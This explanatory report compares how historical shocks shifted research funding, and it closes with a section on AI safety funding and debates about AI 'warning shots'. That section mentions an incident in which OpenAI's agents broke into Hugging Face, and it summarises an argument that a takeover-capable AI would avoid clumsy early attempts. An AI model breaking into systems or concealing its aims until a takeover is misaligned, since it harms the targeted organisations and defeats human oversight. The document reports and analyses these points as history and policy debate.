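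Funders appear to matter for a slower response, the shift of each country's research toward the diseases that burden its own population. Zhou and colleagues also found that research had become more than twice as responsive to this burden since 1990. *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the growth in responsiveness in lower-income countries was nearly 40% smaller when papers with philanthropic funding were removed. Corporate funding stayed with profitable chronic diseases. But only 10% of the papers had any information on funders, and other funders might have supported some of the same work if charities had not.

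The design's main weakness is that the WHO does not choose its alerts at random. *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* lists "potential public interest" among the WHO's criteria, along with whether the news is already public. Scientists may therefore be responding to the publicity that also prompted the alert. This is a bigger problem for the claim that an official warning attracts research by itself than for the claim that sudden public danger does. The data also stop in 2021, so they cannot show how long the COVID-19 surge lasted.

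A study in *Nature Medicine*, of which Sugimoto was an author, is less encouraging about the long-term trend. According to Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025), it found that the gap between what scientists study and what makes people ill had narrowed since 1999, but mostly because the diseases themselves had changed. Both findings can be true, since research within a country may follow its diseases more closely than before even if most of the worldwide improvement has another cause.

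### Epidemiology takes in behaviour and economics

The simplest epidemic models divide a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. The number of others that each patient infects is:

R = R₀ × s × k

The average number of people each case infects is R = R₀ × s × k, where R₀ is that number when everyone is susceptible and behaves normally, s is the share of people still susceptible, and k is the level of contact compared with normal. The epidemic grows when R is above 1. If R₀ is 3 and people behave normally (k = 1), it grows until two-thirds of the population have been infected. If frightened people halve their contacts, it stops growing after one-third have been infected. If they cut contacts to a third of normal, it stops growing at once, but cases will rise again when the fear fades and people resume contact. A model that keeps k fixed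 cannot produce such waves.

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the virus could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. The team called that scenario unlikely. The estimate was a useful warning about an uncontrolled epidemic, but a poor guide to how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, since many people would have stayed at home without one.

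Economists had data on what people actually did, such as the mobile phone records Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring places with different rules. Visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. So lifting an order would not bring most customers back while they were still afraid. The evidence comes from the first months of the pandemic, when fear was probably at its highest.

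Other economists put such choices into the epidemic models. In *Modern Infectious Diseases*, Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner set out a framework for weighing the economic and health effects of different policies, which depend partly on how unequally the risk of infection is spread. In a model of the United States in SUERF's *The role of contact tracing in the long pandemic war*, tracing patients' recent contacts controlled the epidemic considerably better than testing a random fifth of the population every week. SUERF cites supporting evidence from Fetzer and Graeber, who studied a spreadsheet error that had delayed contact tracing for nearly 16,000 cases in England.

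Canada's rapid competition funded 52 medical projects, averaging C$702,000 each, and 47 social and policy projects, averaging C$378,000 each. Social and policy research therefore received nearly half of the awards and about a third of the money. This split is one measure of how much funders valued such research, but the smaller grants do not necessarily mean that they thought it less important, because surveys and models usually cost less than laboratory work.

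### Where the wider view failed

Governments closed schools in March 2020 without knowing how much children spread the virus. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, argued that researchers should have made safe reopening a priority, because losing a year of school at the wrong age can affect a person's whole career. But most studies of schools were too small or too badly designed to settle the question, and no federal agency had funded a large national one by the end of the year. The NIH's institute for child health received none of the billions Congress had provided.

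Researchers were also slow to take account of inequality. Politicians called the virus a "great equalizer" until state figures showed that it was infecting and killing people of colour at higher rates. An average level of contact hides such differences. If office workers cut their contacts to 20% of normal and an equal number of warehouse workers cut theirs to 80%, the average is 50%, but the warehouse workers face much more of the danger. Social epidemiologists had studied the effects of poverty and working conditions on health since the 1980s, but the people who ran the response had mostly trained in biology or medicine.

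Politics was the hardest factor to include in models. Vaccines arrived much faster than most experts had expected, but many Americans refused them, and Republicans were much more likely to refuse than Democrats. Modelers can represent refusal with a single number, but they cannot easily predict how that number will change when a president endorses a treatment or people stop trusting a health agency.

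Economists and epidemiologists have continued to work together. A December 2025 report from Umeå University describes a workshop where they reviewed each other's research on how trust, deprivation, ethnicity and mental health affect the course of a pandemic. A single workshop is only weak evidence that either field has changed lastingly.

### What remained by 2025 and 2026

The number of new COVID-19 papers has fallen since its peak in 2021 and 2022, but funding is harder to track. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026) tracked awards from 330 funders between January 2020 and December 2025. The awards with published amounts came to $25.9 billion, of which at least $19.3 billion was for coronaviruses alone. Research on unknown pathogens that might cause a future pandemic came second, with between $1.1 billion and $1.8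 billion.

These totals combine six years, so they do not show how much coronavirus funding continued after the emergency. They probably also overstate the imbalance, because more than half of the records came from an earlier database that covered only COVID-19. Even so, hantaviruses, which rodents carry, received at most $59 million in those six years. Congress and other funders had paid mainly for research on the last pandemic. Less than 6% of the money went to projects involving an institution in a low- or middle-income country.

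The effects on careers are uncertain. *Healthy Debate* predicted in 2020 that the new funding would lead young investigators to build careers on COVID-19. Those who later want to leave the subject may be penalised for changing fields again. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to be admitted the further they had moved from their earlier field, even among applicants with similar grades and test scores. The estimated penalty was 74% smaller for those with a recommender in the new field, but that difference could be due to chance. The study covers doctoral applicants, and established scientists may face different obstacles.

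Research on illness that continues after an infection gained from the pandemic. Doctors had long neglected myalgic encephalomyelitis, a disabling condition that often follows a viral infection. COVID-19 left so many people with similar symptoms that Congress gave the NIH $1.15 billion in December 2020 to study what patients had named long COVID. In 2025 the US health department closed the office that coordinated the government's work on long COVID.

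Other programmes also lost support. An article in Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, had called for steady funding in place of sudden surges, and for NIH grants that last seven years instead of five. But in March 2025 the NIH stopped funding a $577 million group of centres that it had set up three years earlier to find drugs against viruses that might cause the next pandemic. In August the health department began to close 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said such vaccines did not protect people well enough against upper airway infections. Many scientists objected that the COVID-19 vaccines had prevented many deaths even when they failed to prevent infection, and that no other method could produce a new vaccine as quickly.

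## What decided how much research moved, where it went and how long it lasted

The effects of the six shocks differed greatly in size. NIAID's biodefence spending rose about fifty-fold between fiscal 2000 and 2005, while Jesse Gelsinger's death mostly led to new rules for gene therapists. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Type of shock | Who controlled the money | Ready beforehand | Main change | Displacement | Duration |
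|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | A rival's achievement | Congress and the military | Plans for satellites, missiles and student aid | A space programme, more grants, many more science students | No clear loss | Fast growth for about ten years; NASA and a much larger NSF survived |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An accident with the field's own product | The NRC and power companies | Critiques of control rooms; a method for calculating risk | Research on operators and on risk | Work on large pipe breaks and advanced reactors, during general cuts | Risk research lasted; the first human-factors programme ended in 1985 |
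| Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | A death in the field's own trial | The NIH and drug companies | Calls for closer monitoring; work on safer viruses | Stricter reporting; a move to other viruses | Some trials stopped; the wider loss is unknown | Several slower years; first US approvals in 2017 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An attack, probably from inside the field | Congress, through NIAID | A small research programme and a medicine stockpile | Large budgets for a list of dangerous microbes | Probably some basic bacteriology | About $1.6 billion a year until 2009, then about $1.3 billion until 2014 |
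| Financial crisis, 2008 | A failure in the system the field studied | Universities, central banks, a few donors | Models of borrowers' finances | Banks and lending problems in existing models | Research on "sudden stops" in foreign money | Still visible ten years later |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A new disease | Governments and companies | mRNA vaccine platforms | A rapid move by scientists from every field | 10–12% less output on unrelated subjects | Fewer papers after 2022; US programmes closed in 2025 |

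Every field had something ready before its shock, so preparation can't explain why some changes were larger than others. It does help explain what the money bought.

### Blame and calls for help

After Sputnik, the anthrax letters and the outbreak of COVID-19, governments asked scientists for help and substantially increased their funding. After the other three shocks, politicians and the public blamed the field involved, or at least asked why it had failed, and none of those fields received a comparable increase in public money.

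Fast growth does not always make a research programme large. Human-factors research at the NRC grew faster after Three Mile Island than the NSF's budget did after Sputnik, but it started from almost nothing and remained a tiny programme.

The anthrax letters seem to be an exception, since they probably came from a biodefence laboratory. But a budget seems to depend on whom officials blame while they are writing it, and in 2001 many officials suspected a foreign enemy. NIAID spent about $7.6 billion on biodefence in the five years to the end of fiscal 2007, before the FBI publicly identified Bruce Ivins as its suspect in 2008. NIAID's spending rose slightly in 2009.

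Blame had more effect on what a field studied, but only where somebody could require a change. The NRC could withhold a reactor's licence, and the FDA could stop a trial. Nobody licenses economic models, and economists edit their own field's journals. Most economists kept their methods, though central banks, which can direct their own staff, changed faster.

Blame may not explain all of the difference in funding. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and gene therapists had few successful treatments to show in 1999. Both fields might have struggled for money even without an accident.

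### Rivals, enemies, diseases and products

The kind of threat influenced how governments responded. A rival's success led Congress to fund rockets and education, and an attack led it to fund vaccines and secure laboratories. Accidents with a field's own product led regulators to change how people used it.

Whether the threat was an outbreak or an attack may also have affected how long the money lasted. Health agencies can tell when an outbreak ends by counting cases, but they have no similar count of people who might be planning an attack, so it is harder to argue that the danger of one has passed.

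SARS is a test case because NIAID funded research on it during the biodefence expansion. The disease, caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China in early 2003, infecting about 8,000 people and killing nearly 800 before health authorities contained it that summer. NIAID raised its funding for SARS research from at most $5 million a year to $51 million, according to STAT News figures cited by Quartz. The $51 million was less than a twentieth of what the institute spent on biodefence in 2003.

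Interest in SARS research did not last. Jairam Lingappa, an epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, co-authored several SARS studies in 2003 and 2004 and then turned to the genetics of HIV infection. He told Quartz that the new work suited his interests, but that he probably switched mainly because SARS had become less of a threat and funding had dried up as a result. Lisa Gralinski, a coronavirus specialist who later had to explain why she studied these viruses, recalled that researchers in those years had to put their work in a broader context to make it seem significant to the NIH.

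Neither SARS nor the anthrax letters returned to the United States in the following years, yet biodefence kept most of its budget. Fear of an enemy is one possible reason. Another is that the government had committed to laboratories, regional centres and purchases of medicines that it could not easily abandon. The rapid growth of the NIH's total budget also ended after 2003, and a small new subject with few specialists was easy to neglect. A single comparison cannot separate these explanations, and Lingappa's account is only one researcher's experience.

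### People who could move

The cases fit Myers's finding that researchers already close to a topic move to it first. Biodefence could expand quickly because the United States already had thousands of microbiologists, whereas the first fellowships after Sputnik took years to produce new scientists. Nuclear engineers could not quickly become psychologists, so the NRC paid the Human Factors Society to plan its research. During the pandemic, a physicist or economist could start working on COVID-19 with a computer and public data.

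Scientists who can easily join a subject can also easily leave it. Lingappa went back to other infections, and many authors who wrote about COVID-19 published only one paper on it. People who trained for the new subject have fewer alternatives, as young physicists found when their funding fell around 1970.

Some shocks push scientists out of a subject without offering money for another. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that brought scientists with links to China under suspicion. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,926 scientists in the United States who had each written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The comparison group was 13,685 scientists whose foreign co-authors had all come from other countries,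 matched to the first group on field, career stage, earlier funding, publications, citations and how far they had already tended to change subject.

From 2019 to 2023, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group. They also moved further from their earlier subjects, judged by the journals they cited, the measure Hill and colleagues used for the pivot penalty. Many changed subject before they won any new grant, so they were not simply following money they had already received.

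Moving seemed to help. Among scientists who changed subject, those with Chinese co-authors received about as much federal money as the comparison group. The losses were concentrated among those who stayed. But the benefit was uneven:

- In the fields where the most scientists had stopped publishing, such as nanotechnology and particle physics, those who moved further lost more funding.
- Moving gave scientists of Asian descent no clear protection.
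- Senior scientists benefited, whereas junior scientists did not, although there were signs that the juniors changed subject more.

A scientist may therefore have the skills to move and still gain nothing from it. Some may have stopped applying for federal grants, and some reviewers may have been biased against them. Li and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but tested neither.

Two other problems make the results less certain. Scientists chose whether to change subject, so those who moved may have had better contacts or more promising ideas than those who stayed. The pandemic also began a year into the period, and China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, which could have harmed scientists with Chinese partners even without the China Initiative.

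### Energy research after the oil embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and prices rose steeply. Federal energy research had until then been mainly nuclear. Dooley (2008), in *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, found that nuclear power received more than 70% of the money in the 1960s. Total spending tripled from $2.45 billion in 1974 to $7.47 billion in 1980 (both in 2005 dollars), and small programmes grew fastest.

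| Programme | 1974 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | $32 million | $1,360 million |
| Fossil fuels | $143 million | $1,410 million |
| Energy efficiency | $29 million | $511 million |

Part of this expansion built on older plans. By the late 1960s the government had already shifted much of its nuclear research towards breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Its research on synthetic fuels, such as petrol made from coal, went back to the Second World War. After the embargo the government spent much more on both. Annual spending on the breeder programme, for example, rose from $643 million in 1973 to $1.69 billion in 1977.

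Federal spending then fell almost as steeply, to $3.15 billion by 1988, only 29% above its 1974 level. The government ended the breeder programme, on which it had spent nearly $16 billion between 1968 and 1985, along with its synthetic fuel and large solar demonstration programmes. The Reagan administration believed the government should develop energy technologies only where the market was unlikely to do so in a reasonable time.

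Reagan's policy cannot explain the whole decline, because spending began to fall before he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), which leaves out basic research, puts the peak in fiscal 1979 and annual spending in the late 1990s about three-quarters lower. Dooley's *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Private Sector Investments in Energy R&D* (2010) reported that companies' spending also fell from its peak and reached its lowest point in 1999.

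Funding for basic research held up much better than funding for applied research. Dooley puts the share of basic energy science and similar work at about 20% of the total at the start of the 1980s and nearly 40% by 1988. Multiplying the 1981 and 1988 totals by these shares gives about $1.3 billion for basic research in both years, while everything else fell from about $5.3 billion to $1.9 billion.

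Patents show how inventors responded to the same events. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, counted successful American patent applications by filing year. There were 10 for solar energy in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

Across 11 energy technologies, he estimated that a lasting 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases energy's share of patents by about 3.5%. Inventors respond gradually, because they judge future prices partly by past ones. In his model, the share of the full effect that has appeared after n years is:

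1 − 0.829ⁿ

This gives 17% after one year, 61% after five and 85% after ten. The jump in solar patents was far larger than the average effect, partly because there had been so few before.

In most of the technologies, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that inventors were running out of good ideas. Later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents than the older ones, even after he allowed for the number of patents that could have cited them. In an earlier paper, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 1999), he rejected a loss of political support as the cause because patenting fell while President Carter was in office and support for energy research was at its highest. Inventors might also have expected prices to fall soon, which a model based on past prices would miss.

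The 1999 paper also suggests why the first response was so fast. Patents on new ways to supply energy, such as solar power, responded most strongly to current prices. Popp thought some of these inventions already existed and their owners took them "off the shelf" when high prices made them worth selling. An early surge of this kind uses up work done before the shock, so it is a poor guide to how much new research will follow.

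### What a new institution preserves

Congress also set up the Federal Energy Administration in 1974, merged several research programmes into another agency in 1975, and combined the two agencies in the Department of Energy in 1977. The department still exists, but it could not prevent the cuts to applied research. The Office of Financial Research also shrank, even though it had its own income from fees.

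Institutions seem to protect work they must do every day better than research that others can postpone. The utilities' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations still inspects plants, whereas the NRC's human-factors research stopped after six years.

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, it reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet and slowed many of them badly.

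The computer scientists William Scherlis and Stephen Squires soon sent a confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the agency founded as ARPA after Sputnik. They proposed a team that would work around the clock during emergencies and coordinate prevention. According to Communications of the ACM, the memo led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University on November 14, twelve days after the attack. The team could start so quickly partly because it joined an institute that the federal government already funded.

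The worm's effect on research is harder to establish. The team's main job was to warn people about attacks and help them repair their systems, which is a service rather than research. Researchers were also already studying computer viruses and ways to detect intruders before 1988.

One of the worm's methods was a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for. The excess spills into other parts of the computer's memory, which can let the attacker take control of the machine. In 1998 researchers published StackGuard, a tool that blocked many such attacks, but in 2001 the Code Red worm still used a buffer overflow to infect several hundred thousand computers. Researchers had not necessarily ignored the problem, since software companies and users may be slow to adopt a defence.

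The timing of the funding also suggests other causes. Congress passed a law to support cybersecurity research in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. Crediting the worm with a change in research would require evidence that papers and grants on computer security grew faster after 1988 than before, and faster than the rest of computer science, which was already expanding rapidly. The emergency team shows that a shock can produce a lasting institution within days without necessarily redirecting a field.

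### New words in Estonian grants

A change in the wording of grants may look like a change in research. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) examined this possibility in Estonia, which borders Russia. It analysed 17,952 records of Estonian research projects from 2000 to 2019, a period that includes the start of the war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in 2014.

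They first collected 5,449 abstracts of papers related to war or crises and the same number on other subjects, matched by field and year. They then scored each project by how much more the vocabulary of its title and summary resembled the war and crisis papers than the others. They made separate scales for open discussion of war, dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses), and eight practical areas such as energy and medicine.

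After 2014 the average score for dual-use technology began to rise faster than its earlier trend, but the score for open discussion of war did not. The average for computing rose from 0.0072 before 2014 to 0.0091 after, and the average for energy rose from 0.0076 to 0.0093, while the average for materials fell from 0.0040 to 0.0025. When Gao and Ding gave more weight to better-funded projects, they found an immediate jump in 2014 instead of a gradual rise.

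They conclude that Estonian research adapted to the threat by developing useful capabilities, and was not merely relabelled. But they measured only words, so their evidence does not settle the question. An engineer who studies how to repair power lines after storms might, after 2014, describe the same project as work on "resilient infrastructure" and "security of supply". Her score could rise without any change to her experiments. The lack of openly military language rules out only the crudest relabelling, since a civilian applicant would be more likely to write about resilience than about war.

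The shift may have had causes other than the war. Horizon 2020, the European Union's large research programme, also began in 2014 with its own priorities, and the records include European grants. Many projects that started that year must have been planned before the fighting. Gao and Ding had no comparison country and describe their results as associations. Portugal and Ireland also took part in Horizon 2020 but are much further from Russia, so a similar shift there would suggest that the war was not the main cause.

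The citation measure that Li and colleagues used could show whether Estonian scientists had also begun to cite different journals.

### The shocks that changed nothing

All six main cases are famous, and they are famous partly because something changed. This is the main weakness of comparing them.

Suppose 100 shocks occur and 20 of them redirect a field. If historians cover 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, a reader who studies the 20 covered cases will find that 75% of them redirected a field, although only 20% of all the shocks did.

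Few people remember the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. The fuel survived, and the NRC's budget for human-factors research hardly changed the following year. A fair comparison of shocks should include Davis-Besse as well as Three Mile Island.

Choosing famous cases also makes it hard to judge the separate factors. All six fields in the table had proposals or methods ready. Large changes may require such preparation, or most fields may have unused plans at any time, including fields that never change. Only a sample that includes unprepared fields and unsuccessful proposals could tell these possibilities apart.

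Six cases are also too few for the number of possible explanations. Even if blame, the type of threat, the supply of people and the presence of a new institution each had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and at least ten would have no case. Several factors also occur together. The three fields that governments called on for help all faced an outside threat, or what officials took to be one, so the table cannot show whether the call for help or the threat brought the money.

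A fair sample would need the following:

- A list of shocks chosen by a fixed rule, without regard to what happened to research. For reactors, the list might include every event in which a plant lost cooling water, whether or not the fuel melted.
- A similar field for each shock that did not experience it, with the same trend in funding and publications beforehand.
- Several years of data from before each shock and at least ten from after it, using the same measures of money, people and subjects for every field.
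- Judges who classify each shock, for example by whether officials blamed the field, without knowing how research changed afterwards.

Existing studies meet some of these conditions. Zhou and colleagues used thousands of WHO public health alerts instead of a few famous epidemics, but the WHO chooses its alerts partly by public interest. Li and colleagues had a carefully matched comparison group, but they studied only one shock. They began with 13,104 scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and found suitable matches for only about half, so their results may not apply to the rest.

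The sample would also have to be much larger than six. If shocks redirected half of the fields that governments call on for help and a fifth of the fields that they blame, researchers would need about 39 shocks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Smaller accidents and local outbreaks might provide that many, but fields may respond differently to a very large shock.

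## AI safety before July 2026: earlier shocks and predictions about an accident

AI safety research had been through two shocks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In November 2022, the field lost one of its largest donors, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot whose success led governments to fund safety research. Neither shock was an AI accident, but people in the field had long argued about what effect one would have.

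### Who paid before 2022

A few wealthy donors paid for most of the early research outside companies. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruism alone in 2019. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good with their time and money.

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money from Skype, gave through another fund from 2019. Some donors had grown rich from cryptocurrency, including an anonymous donor who gave $15.6 million in 2021 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit.

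Open Philanthropy's annual AI grant totals varied widely because one large grant could cover several years. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, found that the totals had been rising by about $9 million a year, but that this trend explained only 40% of the variation between years. A moderate rise or fall after a shock would therefore be hard to distinguish from the usual swings.

### The collapse of FTX

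Sam Bankman-Fried, a supporter of effective altruism, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million, as Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. Much of the money went to causes other than AI safety, such as vaccines and effective altruism itself. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that AI safety projects received about $32 million between February and August. At that pace they would have received more than $60 million in a full year, compared with the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

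FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff resigned on the day of the filing and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. At least 20 researchers at leading universities held grants of more than $100,000 each, according to ABI, an American bankruptcy organisation. Many recipients had to return money received after August 11.

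*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a much larger figure from the *New York Times*, which counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, which builds AI models as well as studying their safety. Anthropic kept the money, and the bankruptcy administrators later sold the shares to other investors. The remaining $30 million or so is close to the estimate for safety grants.

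Kahn (2022) warned in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that safety research could lose money and, if the scandal discredited effective altruism, attract fewer talented students. Funding held up fairly well. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million for AI safety in 2023 and, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, about the same in 2024. That was roughly twice the 2019 estimate, though less than the field might have received if FTX had survived. Open Philanthropy also gave $753,162 to help individual grantees of the Future Fund change their career plans.

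The effect of FTX's bankruptcy on recruitment is almost impossible to isolate, because ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks later and drew new people to the subject. The bankruptcy mainly left researchers more dependent on the remaining donors, and it gave them no scientific reason to study anything different.

### ChatGPT and the government institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large AI models that developers use to build many different products. This was roughly four times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety.

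The comparison overstates the government's early commitment to safety, because ministers first presented the money as a way to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. Like Sputnik, ChatGPT had demonstrated a capability without injuring anyone, so ministers worried about falling behind. Safety became the main purpose over the next few months. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned about a race to build powerful AI, to lead the taskforce.

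In November 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. That week the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. The 28 countries at the summit signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of AI.

This sequence fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. ChatGPT got ministers' attention, and people who had worked on AI safety for years supplied the arguments and much of the staff. Companies added smaller sums. In October 2023 an industry group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million safety fund, and OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants in December.

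In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He wanted the center to work with companies voluntarily, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, and assess foreign AI systems.

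Some of this was relabelling, since both institutes had tested models for cyber and biological risks under their old names. AISI also kept funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Researchers who studied bias and other social harms had more reason to worry. Kahn had described a bitter split between them and people who worked on AI safety, and the renaming put government money more firmly on the side of AI safety. The change followed new governments in both countries and growing concern about competition with China, and no accident caused it.

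### What counts as a warning shot

In AI safety writing, a warning shot is an AI failure serious enough to raise concern about worse ones, yet survivable. Writers use the term loosely, so AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collected definitions of it and several related terms:

- A **warning shot** is a worldwide disaster that makes people worry more about later ones and so lowers existential risk, which is the danger of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.
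- A **fire alarm** makes everyone aware that it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for doing so. It need not cause harm.
- A **warning sign** is any event that increases concern about an existential risk, whether or not it is a catastrophe.
- A **trigger event** is a shocking, well-publicised incident that vividly reveals a social problem.

The first definition is flawed because it includes the response to the event. If an AI system killed thousands of people and governments did nothing, the event would not qualify, so nobody could ever find a failed warning shot. To test whether accidents change anything, we have to define them by what happened and how much harm they did.

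AI Impacts also listed events that campaigners had used to argue for new rules. The harm an event caused poorly predicts the response to it. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, hurt nobody, while mad cow disease killed people. Neither had much to do with genetically modified crops, yet opposition to modified food rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and the European Union in effect stopped approving new modified crops. By contrast, the suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory had led to no significant policy change by 2023.

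AI Impacts did not study every case closely, and most of the events on its list led to something. It also attributes the Vienna Convention to the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments adopted that treaty two months before scientists published the discovery.

### Would a disaster shut down AI research?

The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that an AI accident would substantially curtail research if the public could blame a laboratory. An industrial accident gives voters, journalists and politicians a culprit, whereas a natural disease leaves people with nobody to punish except a few officials. Three Mile Island did not clearly kill anyone, yet in this account it led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build. The post predicts that if a well-known technology company caused millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn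 it, and anyone trying to build something similar would face enormous costs.

In this argument, politicians would probably respond much as they did after September 11, when the United States created new agencies and expanded its intelligence budgets but also invaded Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. The argument does not depend on politicians acting wisely.

One participant in the wider debate gave probabilities for a similar prediction. He considered a sudden catastrophe, unmistakably caused by an AI system, that killed at least a million people in or near a rich country. He thought there was a more than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and a more than 50% chance that it would stop for a year.

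Three Mile Island supports the argument less than it seems to, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, whereas AI companies were attracting more investment every year. The response to Jesse Gelsinger's death is a better precedent for a quick halt, but the FDA already had the power to stop gene therapy trials. No American agency had a similar power over AI training, so Congress or the president would have had to find one.

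Commenters on the post raised other difficulties. Experts might disagree for a year about whether an AI system, human hackers or bad equipment had caused a disaster. Companies could move to countries with weaker rules. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and regulation of civilian reactors did little to restrain nuclear weapons. If powerful AI needs rare and expensive chips, governments can find their users, but if it eventually runs on an old laptop, a ban would be very hard to enforce.

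Several of the critics still expected a very large disaster to lead to strong regulation. They doubted that a small accident would do the same, and they thought small accidents were more likely.

### The argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, was more pessimistic. In 2021 he advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. One obvious goal was to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Few scientists do this work, governments fund much of it, and no large industry depends on it. Soares wrote in 2022 that campaigners had achieved almost nothing, even after a pandemic that killed millions. AI companies have far more money and influence than virologists who do these experiments, and the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate, so he expected governments to do even worse after an AI accident.

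This argument is stronger than saying that governments handled COVID-19 badly, because it compares AI with a problem that should have been easier to solve. The Biden administration also proposed about $30 billion for American pandemic preparedness as part of a large spending bill, but the version that passed in 2022 did not include the money, which further supports the argument.

But COVID-19 is one case, and nobody has established that an experiment caused it. Governments did spend heavily to prevent computer failures in 2000, and after the Cold War the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Since Soares wrote, President Trump has also ordered stricter American rules on risky virus experiments, although the order came more than five years after the pandemic began. Soares was right that no quick restriction followed, but his evidence does not show what governments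 would do after an accident with a known cause.

### How a strong response could go wrong

Some writers worried more about a strong response to an accident than about a weak one. Strict rules are most likely in countries where developers already take safety seriously, and the developers there are the most likely to obey. A law might therefore slow careful companies while reckless ones carried on elsewhere. An accident could also convince governments that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing to build, or turn AI researchers against safety work if they saw that work as an excuse for bad regulation.

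Whether careful developers would suffer most depends on who has the accident and who must follow the new rules. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA halted trials at several other institutions. Pharmaceutical and nuclear regulators control access to large markets, which gives foreign companies a reason to comply.

Research money might go to the wrong subjects too. A commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that Congress would award new grants by criteria that made sense to Congress, and compared the likely result with American cancer research after President Nixon launched his "war on cancer" in 1971. Biodefence gives some support to this worry. After the anthrax letters, NIAID concentrated on a list of named pathogens, and many microbiologists adapted their applications to it. After an AI accident, a government might similarly pay for defences against whatever the AI system had done.

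In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect people to learn the wrong lesson from an AI accident. They argue that an AI system capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any accident that people survive would involve a weaker system. Companies could then say the accident revealed nothing about stronger ones. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might demand freedom to build better AI for defence.

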